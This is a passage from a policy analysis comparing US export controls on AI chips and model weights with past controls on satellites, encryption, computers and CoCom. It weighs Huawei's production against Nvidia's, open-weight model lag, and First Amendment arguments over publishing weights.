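A law may also adapt too slowly to new chips. The Clinton White House made this argument in 1999 about having to wait six months to raise the notice level for computers. The AI bill could cause a similar problem because its limit of 4,800 TPP is less than a third of an H200's performance, so more and more new data center chips will probably exceed it. Under the Senate bill, Commerce would have to refuse every license to send those chips to China and wait at least two years before changing the limit.

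The defense act version reduces this risk for the ban because Congress would have to decide again before extending it. That is an advantage over the satellite law, which stayed in force for more than a decade without anyone having to reconsider it.

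## How closely AI chips and model weights resemble the earlier cases

The satellite and encryption controls cost American companies sales while foreign companies offered similar products. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little support to the common criticism that AI chip controls will do the same for the most advanced chips, because no foreign company can yet make comparable ones in large numbers. The comparison works better for model weights, since anyone can download Chinese models that are only months behind the best American ones.

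### Lewis on six earlier controls

James Lewis, the Commerce contact for the 1999 computer rule, makes the broadest version of the argument in an article for CEPA. He argues that American controls on six technologies hurt American companies without much weakening any opponent's military. Besides satellites, encryption and computers, he cites machine tools, imaging satellites and drones. When the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, for example, Turkey developed its own, which now compete with American ones. He expects the chip controls to leave China with a stronger chip and AI industry.

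Lewis is more certain about some of this history than the evidence allows. He writes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until 1999, but Commerce argued at the time that American encryption products still dominated the world market. American satellite makers did lose sales, but they had regained their market share before satellites left the Munitions List. Lewis also mentions a successful control on the know-how for making military jet engine parts. Advanced chips may resemble jet engines more than satellites, because very few companies know how to make them.

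His comparison with the computer limits is stronger. Foreign buyers got around those limits by linking many slower machines, and officials had to keep raising the threshold as computers improved. The current measure, TPP, has both weaknesses. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, already makes up for slower chips by linking more of them, and plans systems of 8,192 chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. But in 2000 a foreign laboratory could buy as many ordinary computers as it could afford, while Huawei's chips are scarce.

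### What CoCom's history suggests

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) compare the chip controls with CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. They expect the chip controls to weaken over time, for three reasons.

Control lists tend to grow. CoCom's members wanted to block military goods and leave other trade alone, but almost anything that strengthened the Soviet economy could also help the Soviet military. By the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to ignore them.

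The Soviet Union got much of the technology despite export controls. About 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal it by the early 1980s. The Pentagon calculated from a defector's documents that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade.

Finally, the controls caused quarrels among the allies. Toshiba Machine of Japan and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union milling machines, which the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused to sell until it learned that French companies were supplying similar equipment.

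Lind and Mastanduno cite a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that CoCom's controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But they think the Soviet Union stayed behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. For example, managers at one Soviet chemical plant asked a British supplier to change the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Chinese companies are much better at learning from foreign technology and improving on it, so Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to be less effective against China.

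Lind and Mastanduno also expected the second Trump administration to keep extending the controls, but it has loosened some and tightened others. Their warning about bargaining with export controls fits recent events better. American officials in the 1970s and 1980s loosened or tightened controls to reward or punish Soviet behavior, which made it hard for companies to plan. Lind and Mastanduno see the same problem in the H20's release from controls during trade talks.

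### Could China buy similar chips elsewhere?

Foreign availability was a strong argument for loosening the earlier controls. European companies built satellites, and hundreds of foreign encryption products were on sale by 1999. For AI chips, the main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of total computing power for 2026, measured in Nvidia H100s. The H100 is a 2022 chip with about the same TPP as the H200.

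| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip on 4-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
| Memory speed of the same chip (gigabytes per second) | Up to 4,000 | 8,000 |

Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Its chips fail the legal test for foreign availability on both quality and quantity when judged as replacements for Nvidia's best chips.

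Even this output relies on foreign parts. Analysts who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025 found memory from South Korea and processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

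Estimates of Huawei's production have differed widely. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. But even if Epoch AI's figure for 2026 were too low by the same factor of four, Huawei would produce only about 15 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei says its chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is weak evidence of their quality, since Nvidia sells so few chips there. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reported that Huawei cannot fully meet Chinese demand and plans hardly any exports. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), however, reported that the company was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. A data center in Brazil therefore cannot replace its American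 supplier as easily as a satellite operator could in 2005.

The answer also depends on which American chip is being compared. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, more than three times that of the H20. A million H20s would provide as much computing power as 150,000 H100s, or about a sixth of the computing power Huawei will produce this year. But if nine Chinese companies each bought the 100,000 H200s Washington had approved per buyer, they would get more computing power than Huawei produces in a year.

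Foreign availability is therefore a reasonable argument for selling the H20 but a poor one for selling the H200. Even for the H20 the argument is incomplete, because total processing performance (TPP) does not measure the fast memory that makes the chip useful for running models and that Huawei struggles to obtain.

### A few companies make the chips

Controls can delay a rival longer when only a few companies make the product, as CSET found in its history of satellites. Chips fit this description far better than encryption, which any skilled programmer could write. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the densest chips. Each machine costs more than $100 million. Under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped the first sale of one to China, which would otherwise have gone through in 2019.

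China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has had to use older machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that with ASML's best machines, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Nobody can test that prediction, but the older machines clearly limit the chips SMIC can make.

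The controls on chipmaking machines also weaken Lewis's argument. When the United States restricts finished chips, Chinese customers turn to Huawei, which gives Huawei money and a reason to expand. Restricting the machines keeps Huawei from expanding enough to serve those customers. The satellite rules gave European companies a reason to develop alternatives to American parts, but did nothing to stop the companies from making them.

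However, most of the companies that matter are not American. The United States could decide alone which satellites it exported, but it needs the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines, and Taiwan to keep TSMC from supplying Huawei. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei evaded that last control until 2024, using a shell company to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Because there are few producers, strong controls are possible, but only if allied governments help enforce them.

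The US advantage in AI chips may also shrink. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes a RAND researcher who expects Chinese governments to keep supporting high-tech industries even if the economy stays weak. Chinese memory makers are already expanding quickly. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030 because Nvidia is improving too.

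### Nvidia's lost sales

Satellite makers could point to foreign sales they had lost, but Nvidia has grown fast under the controls. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter without any sales of AI computing hardware to Chinese data centers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

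The controls may still be costly despite this growth. After the H20 ban of April 2025, Jensen Huang told investors that the controls had closed off a $50 billion market, Fierce Sensors reported. If he meant $50 billion a year and Nvidia could have won the whole market, the company would have gained about $12.5 billion a quarter, or 12 percent of its latest data center revenue. That is a much larger share than the satellite companies reported losing in 2007, which was about 1 percent of their industry's revenue.

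Two things make Nvidia's real loss from US export controls smaller than it appears. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 even after Washington allowed them, so looser US rules would not bring back all of the revenue. Nvidia can also probably sell most of what China would have bought to its many other customers. Memory is so scarce that the company is reducing the memory specifications of next year's top chip, according to Epoch AI. Satellite makers, by contrast, lost orders in a market that had shrunk by half.

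Lost sales are therefore a weaker argument for loosening controls on chips than they were for satellites. The argument could strengthen if demand for AI chips fell, because Nvidia would have more trouble replacing its lost Chinese sales.

It could also lose some of them permanently. Developers write their programs for a particular company's chips, and Nvidia's software is much more mature than Huawei's. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not finish and went back to Nvidia. If Chinese developers have to keep using Huawei's chips, they will find faults in its software and help fix them. They might then stay with Huawei even if the rules changed, much as satellite builders had little reason to replace parts they had already tested.

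### Rules for China and rules for everyone

The satellite controls applied to buyers everywhere, including close allies, which did much of the damage to American suppliers. The chip controls are aimed mainly at China. Most companies in allied countries can buy Nvidia's best chips freely, so they have much less reason than satellite buyers did to look for a supplier outside American control.

This makes the chip controls cheaper to keep, but they have expanded. The October 2023 update extended license requirements to 43 more countries to stop Chinese companies from buying through subsidiaries and middlemen, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Since November 2026, Japanese data centers have had to consider how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone furthest by capping sales to most of the world, and Europe's quick objections suggest it would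 have repeated the most expensive mistake of the satellite controls.

Allies bear more of the cost of controls on chipmaking machines. ASML and its Japanese competitors lose Chinese sales because of a policy that Washington designed. CoCom had similar tensions, even though its members agreed more closely about the Soviet threat than today's allies do about China. If the Dutch or Japanese government stopped cooperating, China could get machines that the United States cannot replace or block by itself.

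### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The case for the controls is strongest on hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that Huawei is falling further behind. It estimated that the best American chips had about five times the performance of Huawei's, and expected that ratio to reach 17 by 2027. Epoch AI's later estimates are similar, at about seven times now and 17.5 times next year. AI Frontiers adds that Chinese companies have built hardly any AI data centers outside China because they lack competitive hardware.

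Chinese models are much closer to American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common index of test scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the same score as a model Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out in November 2026, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 when it came out in January 2025.

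By this measure, nearly two years of chip controls did not widen the gap. But the measure covers only models that the public can use, and American companies may have had stronger ones internally. If AI is improving faster than it was in early 2025, a 93-day delay may now mean a larger difference in ability.

Chinese developers have managed this partly because the controls never cut them off from American chips. They bought versions designed for China, rented better ones abroad and got others through smugglers. The record therefore shows what they can do with restricted access, but not how well they would do with only Huawei's chips. The November rule on rentals should provide a better test in 2027. If Chinese companies release new models more slowly after losing rented chips, that will be good evidence that access mattered.

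Fewer chips may also limit how many people can use a model once it is trained. DeepSeek restricted access to its service in early 2025, apparently because it could not serve everyone who wanted it. Its founder had said in 2024 that his problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. But AI Frontiers cites media reports suggesting that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were sitting unused, perhaps because inexperienced state-owned companies had bought many of them. Some of the shortage may therefore come from poor management in China.

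Whether the controls have worked depends on what the US government wanted from them. They have not kept Chinese models far behind, but they have greatly limited how much AI hardware China can make for itself or export.

### Downloading a model

Model weights are closer to encryption software than to chips. A company that publishes weights or encryption software cannot take them back, and making another copy costs almost nothing. The main practical difference is that an ordinary computer could run encryption software in the 1990s, while the most capable open-weight models need a server full of AI chips. Chip controls therefore still limit how widely people can use a model after its weights are public.

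The EAR do not apply to most published technology and software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for example on an open website. Entry 4E091 likewise covered only unpublished weights. When BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, it judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

The government could narrow this exclusion. In 1996 the Clinton administration withheld it from encryption software, so Junger needed licenses to post his programs online. A similar change for weights would let Commerce require a license before a developer published a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

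Foreign availability would be a serious problem for such a ban. On December 3 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed American models and about three months behind the leading Chinese open-weight model. A ban on publishing American weights would have removed Ergo but left the stronger Chinese model online. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that two Chinese models could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its business.

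The comparison with encryption is inexact. Once a foreign program used sound 128-bit encryption, an American one could offer little more protection. AI models still vary in capability, so keeping the newest American weights private can preserve a lead of a few months. That lead may be longer for dangerous skills, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a larger gap in cybersecurity than Raschka found for models in general.

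The government has more control when a company keeps its weights private and lets customers use the model over the internet. According to EFF, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and the company responded by shutting them down for everyone. No government could have withdrawn an encryption program from everyone who had downloaded it. But controls on weights do not determine what foreign customers may ask a model to produce. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that regulators have largely neglected this question, even though a model's answers could contain controlled technical information.

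### Are weights speech?

If Commerce required licenses for publishing weights, developers would probably cite the encryption cases of the 1990s, which offer less protection than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein but later withdrew the opinion. The Sixth Circuit's ruling for Junger still stands, but the court protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

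Legal scholars disagree about whether weights are enough like source code for the First Amendment to protect them. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare argues that they are not, because people read and write source code, while weights are long lists of numbers that only determine what a machine computes. On this view, publishing weights is closer to handing over a working device than to explaining how it works. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

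Another Lawfare essay argues, by contrast, that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they contain. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason for a rule and that no less restrictive rule would work. The essay accepts that some regulation could still pass this test.

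These scholars disagree partly because they focus on different parts of how models are made and used. People can't easily read any meaning in a list of weights. But companies train models on human writing, models produce language, and researchers study published weights to learn how models work. A judge who focused on the file might reject a free speech claim that a judge who focused on the researchers would accept.

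Mark and Scher oppose free-speech protection for model weights, but they argue that a rule restricting open releases would be an administrative prior restraint, meaning that officials could block publication in advance. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. The Ninth Circuit majority raised the same objection to encryption licensing. EFF similarly complains that the government imposed its controls on Anthropic's models without clear and fair standards.

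A court might apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Sixth Circuit did for encryption. Under that standard, a rule must serve an important government interest without restricting more speech than necessary. Evidence about foreign models would then matter in court as well as in policy. The government would find it harder to justify a ban on publishing an American model if a better Chinese one were already publicly available.

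Other scholars expect the free speech argument to fail. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the First Amendment case against a California AI safety bill "quite weak", though its writers disagreed about the bill's merits. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who wants courts to protect frontier models, urged supporters to move beyond the "code is speech" argument and look for better test cases. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes his warning that the national security issues will make this difficult.

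None of this would help Nvidia, because a chip is a physical product. It would also do little for a company sending secret weights to a foreign data center, because that company would not be trying to tell the public anything.

### Protecting the user and harming someone else

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can help a criminal hide evidence but not plan the crime. The Pentagon also relied on the same commercial encryption products as everyone else. A capable AI model can give its user new abilities, such as finding weaknesses in other people's computers. Making a model available can therefore cause harm more directly, so the security case for controlling some weights is stronger than it was for encryption.

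Publishing a model's weights also removes some of the developer's safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and block users. Once people have the weights, they can retrain the model for purposes the developer tried to prevent. Just Security describes this as a central fear of those who oppose open models.

But models that find software weaknesses can also help people fix them. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts warned that the controls on Anthropic's models would keep defenders from using the best tools in the time before attackers got something nearly as good. Delaying attackers by six months might be valuable if software companies used the time to fix their products, but much less valuable if the control kept them from using the model to do so.

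### Evidence for ending a control

Officials could decide in advance what would show that an AI control was no longer worth keeping. For chips, one good sign would be Chinese companies choosing Huawei over Nvidia even when both governments let them buy either. Sales figures alone cannot show this while Beijing discourages American chips and Washington restricts them. The price of smuggled chips may be more useful. If Chinese buyers still pay far more than the normal price for an Nvidia chip, the control is denying them something they value.

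A second sign would be large Huawei exports, since buyers outside China can compare its chips with Nvidia's more freely than Chinese buyers can. In mid-2025 AI Frontiers could find only one announced deal outside China, for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. Officials should also watch whether allied companies are avoiding American technology so that they can sell to China. Similar avoidance was a clear warning about the satellite controls years before Congress acted.

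For weights, the most useful figure is how long open models take to match a controlled model on the skill that worried officials. If the gap in cybersecurity is six or seven months, a control on a new model's cyber abilities will lose most of its value after about that long, so a fixed review date would suit it better than an indefinite ban. Officials would also need to know whether people are using open models to cause more harm, which test scores don't measure.

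Outside researchers already collect some of this. Epoch AI estimates chip production and publishes its assumptions, and Raschka, Barry and Mozilla measure how far open models trail closed ones. These sources give a better picture of foreign competition than officials had when they raised the computer limits around 2000. But outsiders cannot see license applications, intelligence about smuggling or how the Chinese military uses American chips. The strategy that the AI OVERWATCH Act would require could bring some of that information together, but the Senate bill would require Commerce to repeat the exercise only if it wanted to change the chip limits.
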